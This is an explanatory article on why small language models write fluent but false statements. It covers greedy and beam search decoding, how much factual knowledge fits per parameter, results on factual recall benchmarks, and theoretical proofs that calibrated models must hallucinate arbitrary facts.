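# Fluent but false text from small language models under greedy and beam search decoding

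## Small language models, decoding and hallucination: the basics

A language model is a program that continues text. Given some opening words, it computes how likely every possible next word or piece of a word is, adds one of them, and repeats. Small models have produced grammatical English for years, but they are much less reliable about names, dates and figures. When a model lacks the right detail, it usually still produces a complete sentence, with a false detail and no hedge. Researchers call these false statements hallucinations. How often they occur depends partly on the model and partly on decoding, the procedure that turns the model's predictions into text.

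A published example comes from Massarelli, Petroni and colleagues (2019), in *How Decoding Strategies Affect the Verifiability of Generated Text*. They gave a model with 1.4 billion parameters the opening of the Wikipedia article on Princess Margaret, the younger sister of Queen Elizabeth II. The continuation correctly had her marrying the photographer Antony Armstrong-Jones in 1960 and divorcing him in 1978. After the divorce, according to the model's text,

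> she married **Group Captain Peter Townsend** in **June** **that same year**

Margaret never remarried. Townsend was a real Royal Air Force officer, his rank is right, and his earlier romance with Margaret was famous, but by 1978 he had been married to someone else for nineteen years.

The text was generated with delayed beam search, which draws the first token of each sentence at random from the 100 most probable candidates. Beam search then looks for a probable continuation, keeping six partial texts at a time. The sentence's opening word, "After", was therefore a random choice, while the wedding came from beam search. Massarelli and colleagues label the Margaret example as cherry-picked. They chose it because ordinary beam search, given the same opening, only repeated the opening sentence. The example illustrates a kind of error but doesn't show how common it is.

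The bold words are the factual details that determine whether the sentence is true. The rest, "she married … in …", could appear in many biographies and stays grammatical whatever name or month is filled in. The division is not perfectly clean, since changing "married" to "met" may also change whether the sentence is true. Some researchers build this division into their data. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes training models on biographies of invented people, such as James Frida Zhu, made by filling sentence templates with details such as a birth date, birthplace and university. The experimenters measure a model's knowledge only on the filled-in words, because a model can predict the template perfectly without having learned any facts about Zhu.

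### Tokens, probabilities and training

The units in which a model reads and writes are tokens: words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand. A common word may be a single token and a rare surname several. For any text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and this list of probabilities is the next-token distribution. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, sets out how these lists fix the probability of a whole text, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

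P(w₁, …, w_T) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

To get a probability distribution for the next token, the network compresses the text so far into a single vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector. The network multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results to get that token's score. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentiated scores, so that every token gets a probability above zero and the probabilities add up to 1.

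The parameters are the numbers that determine all these vectors and the computation between them. Training adjusts them, and they stay fixed while the model generates text. An ordinary model of this kind has no separate table of royal marriages, so whatever it has learned about Margaret is stored in the same parameters as its English grammar.

Training consists of predicting real text. At each position the model outputs its distribution, and the training program checks how much probability went to the token that actually came next. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

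loss = −log P(actual next token | text so far)

Using natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 when the right token has a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 when it has a probability of 0.01. The program adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the average loss, then repeats this with more text many thousands of times. As Aboulalaâ writes, "no term in its objective refers to the world", so a newspaper article that misdates a wedding shapes the parameters in the same way as one that dates it correctly.

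Training can teach a model facts as a by-product of predicting text. Most articles that mention Margaret's husband name the right man, so a model that predicts "Armstrong-Jones" there has a lower loss than one that predicts "Townsend". This works when the training text is mostly right and repeats the fact often enough for a model with limited storage to retain it. When those conditions fail, the softmax still produces probabilities that add up to 1, and some token still has the highest probability.

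### Base models, instruction-tuned models, and what "small" means

A model that has had only this training is a base model. Developers make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further on requests and suitable replies, so that it answers questions, follows instructions and sometimes declines requests. Many small models come in both forms. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-350M-Base*, for instance, is a 350-million-parameter base model that also has an instruction-tuned version of the same size. *LFM2.5 1.2B Base*, a guide for users of vLLM, a program for running models, explains that this larger base model has no chat template, the formatting that separates a user's message from a reply, and that users should give it raw text to continue or train it further.

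A base model that receives a question may therefore answer it and then produce more questions, because pages with one question on them often have several. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) had to cut its base models' answers at the first new line that began another question. The Margaret text, after reporting her death, continues with "Why did Princess Margaret marry Antony Armstrong-Jones?" Base models also don't stop reliably. Their developers often train them on blocks of text of a set length, and *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) points out that such models run on until they have used up the number of tokens allowed. Anyone counting false statements therefore has to decide where the answer ended.

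Ivgi and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on questions that call for lists of facts. They found that, on average, the tuned versions repeated themselves less but hallucinated more.

The meaning of "small" has changed since 2019, when Massarelli and colleagues called their three models small, medium and large, at 124 million, 354 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The biggest models now have on the order of a trillion parameters, and "small" covers everything from about 100 million to a few billion. *Introducing Olmicro*, a November 2026 announcement from Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models in full, presents five base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2 compares the largest of them with SmolLM3, another open model, which has 3 billion. Liquid AI's two 350-million-parameter models are near the bottom of the range.

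Models with similar parameter counts can differ greatly in how much text they were trained on. The 2019 model that wrote that Margaret married Townsend was trained on about 16 billion words of news. The Olmicro models were trained on between 423 billion and 5.07 trillion tokens in the first stage alone. The effect shows up in tests of knowledge. According to Ai2, the largest model in Pythia, an open suite from 2023 that researchers still use heavily, scores around chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The 275-million-parameter Olmicro answers multiple-choice questions well above chance. An error rate measured on a model from 2019 or 2023 is therefore probably a poor estimate for a 2026 model of the same size. A comparison between two decoding methods on the same model is more likely to carry over, but that also needs testing on the newer models.

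### From a distribution to a text

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search keeps a few of the most probable partial texts, extends each by a token, and keeps the best of the results. It repeats this process and finally returns the complete text with the highest score. If beam search keeps only one partial text at each step, it is the same as greedy decoding.

Temperature is a number that reshapes the next-token distribution before a token is drawn at random. Values below 1 shift probability towards the tokens that were already likely, and values above 1 make the probabilities more even. As temperature approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, draws at random from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, which is often set to 0.9 or 0.95.

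Greedy decoding and beam search involve no randomness, so the same model and prompt should yield the same text each time. With random sampling, the output can include Townsend's name on one run and no name on the next. All of these methods use only the model's probabilities. A decoding method can make better or worse use of the information in the model's parameters, but it cannot supply a wedding date that is missing from them.

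### Which errors count as hallucination

Definitions of hallucination vary. *Hallucinations in LLMs*, a survey by Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), includes content that is factually wrong, contradicts itself, or is fabricated without reliable grounds. This definition is too broad for counting false statements, because a contradiction and a wrong date require different checks. A narrower definition is better suited to text continuation, where a hallucination is a fluent statement, presented as fact, that is false or has no basis in any source. Statements with no basis in any source include, for example, an account of a private conversation that nobody recorded.

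Ivgi and colleagues define hallucinations as statements that are untrue relative to the model's training data and prompt. Read strictly, this would not count a common error that the model repeats from its training text. Their scoring is stricter, since it compares answers with a fixed list or with Wikipedia. When prompted to continue a list of 25 planets in the solar system, one model gave the eight planets and then Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno. All five extras count as hallucinations in their scoring, even though books called Pluto a planet for decades. This is the right way to count for a reader who wants to know whether a text is true, but it means that some "hallucinations" accurately repeat what people once wrote.

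Unfaithfulness is a different fault, in which the output contradicts or adds to a document that the user supplied. Massarelli and colleagues' prompt about Margaret describes her as the "younger daughter" of George VI. When beam search was set to block any repeat of a 20-token sequence, the model could no longer copy the whole sentence and called her the "eldest daughter" instead. That statement is unfaithful to the prompt and also false about the world. An output can have one fault without the other. If a newspaper article wrongly dates Margaret's divorce to 1979, a summary that repeats the date is faithful but false, while one that gives the correct year, 1978, is unfaithful. In open-ended continuation there is often no document beyond a line or two of prompt, so most errors can only be errors about the world.

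Incoherent text is neither of these. When Ivgi and colleagues had a model list 25 cardinal directions under greedy decoding, it went on to produce formulas such as "North = (East + South) / 2". These are obvious nonsense, so they won't mislead readers. The Townsend sentence is more troublesome because it has no visible defect, so a reader who does not know the history has no reason to check it.

### What "confident" describes

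Small models' made-up statements sound confident because they lack hedges such as "perhaps" or "reportedly", but the probabilities behind them may be low. As an invented example, suppose that after "Peter Townsend in" the model gives "June" a probability of 0.14, "May" 0.11, and every other token less. Greedy decoding prints "June", just as it would if the probability of "June" were 0.97, and the reader sees the same sentence in both cases.

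A model can also assign a high probability to an invented detail. Ivgi and colleagues suggest this may happen because uncertainty inside the network does not reach the final scores. Even an accurate probability estimates only how often a token comes next in similar text, rather than whether the sentence is true. In Aboulalaâ's example, a token probability of 0.7 is an estimated frequency and not a 70% degree of belief in a proposition.

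A model's explicit statements of confidence are no more reliable than the rest of its text, because it generates them by the same token-by-token prediction. *PatchLens* (2026), a project that adapts research tools for looking inside models so that people without technical training can use them, includes a quiz question about how the 99% in "I am 99% sure that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin" relates to the chance that the statement is correct. Readers can tell whether a stated percentage is informative only by checking the model's claims against the facts.

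## Why small models master grammar before facts

Grammar is easy for a language model to learn because it recurs in every sentence. Once a model has learned how English verbs agree with their subjects, it can apply that pattern to millions of sentences, including ones that never appeared in its training text. But a model can't work out a person's birth date from their name, so it has to store each date separately, and the training text may mention any given date only a few times.

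The information a model must store to learn a fact can be measured in bits. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, gave invented people birth dates drawn from 28 days, 12 months and 200 years. Identifying one of these 67,200 possible dates takes log₂ 67,200, or about 16 bits. A birth city, university, subject, employer and gender bring the total to 47.6 bits per person. The wording around these details, such as "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members", adds almost nothing to what the model must store for each new person.

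Real facts are somewhat easier to guess than random ones. Still, Li (2026) estimates in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that a founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits to store, which a model can't reduce by getting better at English or reasoning.

### Fluent English with few facts

Eldan and Y. Li (2023), in *TinyStories*, observed that models of around 125 million parameters trained on ordinary web text, such as GPT-2 small, could rarely write coherently beyond a few words. They suspected that the variety of facts and subjects in the training data made it harder for the models to learn basic English. So they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands, and trained models of about 1 to 80 million parameters on the stories.

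Each model completed about 50 manually written story openings, ten times each, at temperature 1. GPT-4 then marked the completions out of ten for grammar, creativity and consistency with the opening. The table gives two of these marks for 12-layer models of different widths, where width is the length of the vector that represents each token inside the network.

| Model | Grammar | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
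| Width 64 | 6.19 | 4.75 |
| Width 128 | 7.25 | 7.20 |
| Width 256 | 7.80 | 8.38 |
| Width 512 | 8.46 | 9.11 |
| Width 768 | 8.30 | 9.20 |
| GPT-2 small (125 million parameters) | 5.40 | 4.32 |
| GPT-4 | 8.75 | 9.93 |

Grammar scores approach GPT-4's at smaller model sizes than consistency scores do. The narrowest model scores 2.6 points below GPT-4 on grammar and 5.2 below on consistency. Eldan and Li also found that grammar levels off earlier in training. But grammar's lead is modest. When they rescaled the scores so that their weakest model gets 0 and GPT-4 gets 1, grammar was clearly ahead only at width 64, where it scored 0.42 and consistency scored 0.31. From width 128 upwards, the two are nearly level.

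Consistency here means that a completion fits the opening of a story, not that it is true. Eldan and Li used a much smaller test for facts, with nine hand-written prompts about everyday knowledge and one completion from each model. In one prompt, a boy asks his mother what language people speak in France. The replies from three models were all grammatical, but only one was correct. A model with 28 million parameters and eight layers answered "English", a 21-million-parameter model with one layer answered "Spanish", and a 33-million-parameter model with four layers answered correctly.

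The one-layer model got some facts right but failed every prompt that required keeping track of the story. A 1-million-parameter model with eight layers and a width of 64 kept track of the story on several prompts but got no facts right. Eldan and Li concluded that facts depend more on width and context-tracking more on depth. But nine prompts is a small sample, and the one-layer model has about twenty times as many parameters as the narrow one, so its total size may explain its better score on facts just as well as its width does.

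They used greedy decoding (temperature zero) for most of the printed examples, including these, so that others could reproduce the text. The marks in the table are therefore for different outputs from the stories printed in the paper.

The experiment shows that a model far too small to store an encyclopedia's facts can write several paragraphs of fluent English. The stories contain few facts, but they also have simple sentences and a small vocabulary, so the experiment can't show that removing facts alone made this possible.

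### How many bits of fact fit in a parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li measured storage directly. They trained GPT-2-style models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on nothing but invented biographies, of between 10,000 and 10 million people. Since they knew how many bits each collection contained, they could calculate from a model's loss how many it had learned:

capacity = [N log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + N log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P

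Here N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names, S₀ the number of possible combinations of details, and P the number of parameters. p₁ is the model's average loss on a whole name, and p₂ is its average total loss on one person's details. If the model gives every correct detail a probability of 1, p₂ is zero and it gets credit for all 47.6 bits per person. If it spreads its probability evenly over all possible details, e^p₂ equals S₀ and it gets no credit.

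When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, in varied wording, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, the maximum was about 1 bit per parameter.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random sequences of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured how many fewer bits were needed to describe the sequences given the model. This measures raw storage, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li also checked that their models could use most of what they had stored. They trained the models further to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half, so their figure of 2 bits per parameter is the better guide to how many facts a model can use.

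The number of bits stored per parameter also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to its own small transformers, the type of network behind all these models, and found only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) repeats the 2-bit and 3.6-bit estimates, but its own experiments measure the smallest width at which a transformer memorises a dataset perfectly.

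Studies agree more closely that capacity grows in proportion to size. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) fitted a straight line to models with at most 38 million parameters, excluding token vectors, and the line still held for a model with half a billion parameters in total.

### What a 125-million-parameter model could hold

At 2 bits per parameter, 125 million parameters hold 250 million bits, about 31 megabytes. Dividing the number of bits by 47.6 gives the number of six-detail biographies that would fit. The other rows use the lower capacities that Allen-Zhu and Li measured under worse conditions. In the last two rows, seven-eighths of the training text is "junk" biographies of 100 million other people, who each appear too rarely for the model to learn anything about them.

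| Training conditions | Bits per parameter | Total bits | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 appearances of each fact, no junk | 2 | 250 million | 5.3 million |
| 100 appearances, no junk | 1 | 125 million | 2.6 million |
| 1,000 appearances, 7/8 junk | 0.77 | 96 million | 2.0 million |
| 100 appearances, 7/8 junk | 0.05 | 6 million | 130,000 |

No general-purpose model of this size will store biographies of anywhere near five million people. The estimate in the first row assumes that the training text consists entirely of facts, all equally frequent. It also leaves out the space needed to store the names, which would lower the count to about 4.7 million, and treats all 125 million parameters as available for biographies. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, but Allen-Zhu and Li count only 88 million, because their biographies use just 3,275 different tokens and they exclude the vectors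 for the rest of the vocabulary. Ordinary English needs those vectors, along with parameters for grammar, word meanings and everything else in web text, and nobody has measured how much room that leaves for facts.

For comparison, Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. If the total is close to 14 billion, the amount in the first row is less than 2% of it.

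Developers often compress small models further by storing each parameter with fewer bits, so that the models run on phones and laptops. Allen-Zhu and Li found no loss of facts at 8 bits per parameter, but at 4 bits capacity fell to about 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. This damage can be hard to notice. *Linger and Lose* (2026) describes training models of 2.5 to 50 million parameters on more biographies than they could store. In its most compressed models, whose parameters can take only three values, the share of knowledge that survived compression fell as models got larger, while the penalty in average loss stayed small. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) similarly found that heavily compressed small models still wrote rare words that they could no longer define.

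### Recall depends on how often a fact appears

Not every fact appears 1,000 times in real training text. Li asked released models about 345 computer scientists and 557 institutions, places and other entities, and compared their answers with signs of how often each one appears in writing. Averaged over 140 models, recognition rose from 7% for researchers with fewer than 100 citations to 59% for those with at least 10,000. For the other entities, recognition had a correlation of 0.50 with the number of Wikipedia language editions that had an article on them. Li also had English Wikipedia page views for 78 of these entities, and the correlation with page views was higher, at 0.77.

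Citations and page views are stand-ins for mentions in the training text, which Li couldn't count directly. They also don't measure how often the text states a particular fact, which a model needs to see to learn it. Thousands of texts mention a famous bridge, but few say when it opened. Among the most obscure entities, the models got 30% of names and 26% of years right. Among the most prominent ones, they got 73% of names but only 47% of years.

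Models are also most likely to make up an answer when the question asks for a year. Li found wrong-answer rates of 37% to 47% on questions about years, compared with less than 1% on capitals. Any four-digit number in a plausible range reads naturally, so a small model is especially unreliable when it writes biographies and local histories, which are full of dates. The averages above include many models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. A model with a few hundred million will have stored fewer of the rarer facts.

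### How small models score on factual questions

Li's full test has seven tiers of short questions, from well known to very obscure. Each tier had 200 questions before he removed some ambiguous ones. He assigned questions to tiers by checking which of six reference models, in order of size, could answer them. The first tier includes a question about the capital of Norway, the second includes one about India's first prime minister, and the third includes ones about the year of the Battle of Hastings and the founding year of Hunan Normal University. Every model answered at temperature zero, and another model graded the answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the first four tiers.

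| Model | Parameters | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 135 million | 48 | 23 | 9 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 268 million | 30 | 15 | 8 | 9 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 362 million | 82 | 54 | 13 | 11 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 596 million | 47 | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 800 million | 46 | 42 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 81 | 48 | 9 | 1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 87 | 60 | 13 | 5 |
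| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 95 | 80 | 17 | 6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | 95 | 88 | 31 | 7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | undisclosed | 99 | 99 | 99 | 94 |
| GPT-5.5 | undisclosed | 100 | 100 | 99 | 96 |

Qwen3.5-0.8B, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 all date from 2026. In the third of the seven tiers, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 get nearly everything right, while Qwen3.5-0.8B gets a tenth right. Even the 3-billion-parameter Llama model misses more than two-thirds of that tier. Across 93 open models of all sizes, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the average score over all seven tiers.

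The hardest tiers are a poor measure of what small models know. SmolLM2-360M scored 18% in the seventh tier and GPT-5.5 scored 20%, although a model as small as SmolLM2-360M has stored far less obscure trivia. Li attributes part of the seventh-tier scores to lucky or partly informed guesses. A model that always guesses has an advantage here because a wrong answer scores zero, the same as a refusal.

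When false statements are the concern, how often a model declines instead of answering wrongly matters as much as its score. Li looked at the questions in the three hardest tiers that each model failed to answer correctly. Google's smaller Gemma models gave a wrong answer to 89% to 97% of these questions and almost never declined, while Claude models gave a wrong answer to 3% to 28%. Size alone does not explain the difference, because GPT-4.1 gave a wrong answer at least 98% of the time, while the mini and nano versions of GPT-5 did so only 3% to 4% of the time. Developers can train a model to decline without teaching it more facts.

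Small models also have some internal mechanism for declining to answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the internal vectors of Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B along a single direction made every answer open like a refusal. In Qwen3, however, only about a third of these answers continued as refusals, and the rest went back to supplying content. A base model is even more likely to give a wrong answer when it lacks a fact.

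A second test, *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), shows that large models also lack many facts. It has 1,000 questions, such as which university gave David Hibbett his bachelor's degree, and grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Haas and colleagues made the test harder by deliberately favouring questions that leading models got wrong. Developers rarely publish scores on the original SimpleQA for very small models, which Li attributes to those models scoring near chance.

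### Whether better data or longer training closes the gap

Small models have improved much less at factual recall than on other tests. Li studied 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Models of a given size gained about 2 percentage points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but only 0.13 points a month on Li's factual questions (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33). The gain would have been 1.29 points a month if recall had kept pace with the reported trend for general capability, which doubles per parameter every 3.5 months.

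This is good evidence against a rapid catch-up but weaker evidence that nothing has changed. The top of the interval is still 4 points a year. Li's scoring also counts a refusal as a failure, so if newer models refuse more often, the scores could understate improvement in what they store. And most of the 100 models are larger than the small models discussed here.

Data clearly makes some difference at a fixed size. SmolLM2-360M got 54% of the second tier right, while Qwen3-0.6B, with two-thirds more parameters, got 20%. Size can't explain this gap, because the larger model did worse. Training data may not explain all of it either, since the models differ in other ways too. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments suggest how data could matter. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, adding the junk text cut capacity twentyfold. When they also put a special token in front of every useful biography,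 much as a web address might mark text from Wikipedia, capacity fell only twofold. Junk that repeated the same few facts did no harm.

Showing models each fact 1,000 times instead of 100 doubled their capacity for useful facts, but Allen-Zhu and Li expect little gain from further repetition. Adding more text doesn't raise capacity either. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorise specifics until they reach capacity, then store less about individual passages and more about general patterns. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Ai2's 275-million-parameter Olmicro model could store at most about one bit for every 430 tokens of its training text.

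Developers can still influence which facts a small model stores. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* suggests repeating rare facts more often in the training text. That could make the model reliable on a chosen subject, such as one company's products. If the model is already full, the extra facts would presumably displace others.

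## What a model predicts when it does not know the fact

A model with no stored opening date for a bridge can still predict that a year will follow "The bridge opened in", because thousands of similar sentences in its training text continued that way. But it has no information that favours the right year over other plausible ones, so its probabilities follow what is common after such words and for that kind of subject.

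### The right kind of word

Language models learn these general patterns before they learn individual facts. *How do language models learn facts?* follows a 44-million-parameter model through its training on invented biographies. The model first learned how common each city, university or employer was overall. Its loss then plateaued for a while at the level an ideal predictor would reach using only those overall frequencies. The model linked particular people to particular details only later. The length of the plateau was almost directly proportional to the number of people to learn about.

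Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied how a trained model combines the two kinds of information. They gave Pythia-2.8B, which has 2.8 billion parameters, prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" and measured how much each attention head, a component that carries information forward from earlier words, raised the score of each possible next token. Some heads drew mostly on the words "is in the country of" and raised the scores of many countries, whatever the landmark. Others drew mostly on the subject and raised the scores of words associated with it, even irrelevant ones. One such head raised the score of "basketball" when the prompt asked for Michael Jordan's country. The contributions add up, and the right answer usually gets the highest score because both kinds of information raise it.

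An invented example with a vocabulary of five tokens shows what this addition does. Suppose the wording of the prompt adds 4 to the score of each of four countries, and the Colosseum adds 3 to "Italy" and 3 to "Rome". For a landmark that the model has not stored, the subject adds nothing. The softmax gives these probabilities:

| Next token | The Colosseum | A landmark not stored |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 0.86 | 0.25 |
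| Spain, France, Greece | 0.04 each | 0.25 each |
| Rome | 0.02 | 0.005 |

In both cases the model almost always names a country, so the sentence is grammatical and sensible. But without the subject's contribution, the choice of country is arbitrary. In Pythia the choices would not be evenly spread, because the heads that respond to the wording favour some countries or cities over others, and mostly the same ones for every subject.

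The right-hand column is an inference from these results. Chughtai and colleagues used only prompts whose correct answer was among the model's ten most probable tokens, so they did not observe what happens with an unknown landmark.

### Default answers for unfamiliar subjects

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, tested subjects a model can't have stored facts about. They put computer-generated names into several wordings of the same incomplete sentence and kept answers that ranked in the model's top three for at least five wordings. GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, gave thousands of these consistent answers about people who don't exist.

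A model may guess from the name, making someone called Kye Ji-Su a citizen of South Korea because the name looks Korean. It may also guess from the wording, completing "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" because "was born in" and "London" often occur together in its training text. Saynova and colleagues selected clear cases, so their counts don't show how often models rely on such cues in ordinary text.

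A model's default guess is sometimes right, which makes it hard to tell apart from a stored fact. Saynova and colleagues examined GPT-2 XL's correct answers on 1,209 facts from a widely used test set. They judged that 510 of the answers probably relied on cues such as the form of a name, and that the model was unlikely to have memorised 365 of the facts, because their subjects were too obscure. A correct birthplace in a biography written by a small model is therefore weak evidence that the model has stored anything about the person.

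A model that doesn't know a fact can also make worse predictions than the overall frequencies would give. *How do language models learn facts?* also tested the 44-million-parameter model on 16,000 people absent from its training data. Soon after the model began to learn facts about the people it had seen, its loss on the unseen people rose above the level that the overall frequencies alone would give, because it put too much probability on particular wrong details. Its top predictions for unseen people were still less probable, on average, than those for people it had seen. The paper leaves open which of the known people influence the predictions about an unseen person.

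Numbers have defaults of their own. In many real collections of figures, such as populations and prices, small leading digits are more common than large ones. Benford's law gives the probability that a number starts with digit d:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

About 30% of numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% start with 9. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found a similar skew in a 22-terabyte collection of training text. They then gave six open models seven kinds of arithmetic problem, with answers chosen so that all ten digits were equally common. Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, still overproduced small digits. The digit 1 often made up more than 12% of its output, compared with 10% for an unbiased model. The skew was stronger among the first wrong digits in wrong answers.

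This result is for arithmetic, on a model larger than the small ones discussed here, so it is only indirect evidence about invented figures in prose. If the same bias affects prose, readers would have trouble noticing it, because real populations and prices also tend to start with small digits. An invented population of 14,000, for example, looks ordinary.

### One uncertain word in a sure-looking sentence

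The factual detail is often a small part of a sentence, and the rest can be easy to predict. Take "The first railway station in the town opened in 1887", and count each word and the year as one token. Suppose the model gives each of the first nine tokens a probability of 0.9 and gives "1887" a probability of 0.10. The joint probability is the product of all ten, and the average per token is its tenth root, the geometric mean:

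joint probability = 0.9⁹ × 0.10 ≈ 0.039

average per token = 0.039^(1/10) ≈ 0.72

A sentence with a geometric mean token probability of 0.72 looks fairly safe, but the model gave its one checkable fact, the year "1887", a probability of only 0.10. If that probability were 0.99, the mean for the same sentence would be 0.91. A single low probability is even harder to notice in the mean of a longer sentence. With 29 tokens at 0.9 and one year at 0.10, the mean rises to 0.84, although the date is no more reliable.

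The joint probability is no better as a measure of truth. It would be only about 0.39 even if the year were certain, because the model could have worded the same fact in other ways. Only the 0.10 concerns the date, and it equals the chance of being right only if the model's probabilities are accurate for this kind of detail. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) describes a method that scores an answer by its least confident stretch of words. This method identified wrong answers slightly better than averages over a fixed number of tokens.

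### Why accurate prediction leads to invented facts

Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that for some kinds of fact, better training can't remove these guesses, even if every sentence in the training text is true.

Their result concerns arbitrary facts, such as birth dates, which follow no rule. One of their examples is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. An inequality such as 572 < 120,523 does follow a rule, so a model that has learned the rule can check it.

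The result also requires the model to be calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply this idea to whole statements. If a calibrated model generates each statement in some group with probability z, those statements appear in real text with an average probability of z.

Suppose a model trains on a million documents, each stating one arbitrary fact, and 200,000 of those facts appear only once. The argument then runs as follows:

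1. A statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing, the Good–Turing estimate, uses the share of facts seen once to estimate how much is still unseen. Here, about 20% of new documents will state facts that are absent from the training text.
2. A calibrated model must match this, so it gives roughly 20% of its probability to statements it has never seen.
3. Nothing in the training text separates the true unseen statements from the false ones, and there are far more false ones. Nearly all of that 20% therefore goes to falsehoods.

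With a probability of at least 99%, the exact bound is:

hallucination rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, and miscalibration measures how far the model is from calibrated. With a million documents, the last term is 0.007. If there are a million plausible falsehoods for every fact, the term before it is 0.0003. Both are small, so the minimum hallucination rate is roughly the share of facts seen once, minus miscalibration. Kalai and Vempala also constructed a calibrated model that hallucinates no more often than the share of facts seen once, so nobody can prove a much higher general minimum.

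The proof assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that the model writes without a prompt, and that no unseen statement is especially likely. Kalai and Vempala did not measure what share of facts appear only once in a real training set, but they suggest it might be about half for posts about people's lunches.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by training bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on sets of 10,000 film records with varying numbers of repeats. As the share of records seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to 50%. The hallucination rate was lower than the share seen once because the models were also miscalibrated.

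The share of facts that appear only once in the training text probably greatly underestimates how often small models hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala point out that their argument does not explain why models invent book and article titles, since most real titles appear many times. They suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. A model with a few hundred million parameters lacks room for many facts that appear repeatedly in its training text.

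### Hallucination as a classification error

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the result to models with prompts, models that can answer "I don't know", and models too weak to fit their training data. They did this by linking the generation of true statements to the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

They turn the language model into a judge by setting a cut-off. If E is the set of plausible errors and |E| is the number of them, the judge accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Half the test statements come from real text, which they assume to be error-free, and half are errors chosen at random. Without prompts, the result is:

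err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- **err** is the probability that text drawn from the model contains an error.
- **err_iiv** is the share of test statements that the judge gets wrong. The letters stand for "Is-It-Valid".
- **|V|/|E|** is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. For birthdays it is about 1/364, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.
- **δ** compares the total probability of all the accepted statements under the model with their total probability in real text. It is a measure of miscalibration.

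The judge can make two kinds of mistake, and both mean that the model generates errors. If the judge accepts a false statement, the model generates that statement with a probability above the cut-off of 1/|E|. If it rejects a true one, the model gives that statement a probability no higher than the cut-off. A calibrated model must put as much total probability on statements that don't exceed the cut-off as real text does. The true statements among them can have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest goes to errors. The factor of 2 appears because true and false statements each make up half the test.

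If the training text never mentions the birthdays of a group of people, the judge can do no better than chance on them, so it gets about half the test wrong. By the inequality, the model's error rate on those birthdays is then close to 100%, if the model is calibrated and always gives a date.

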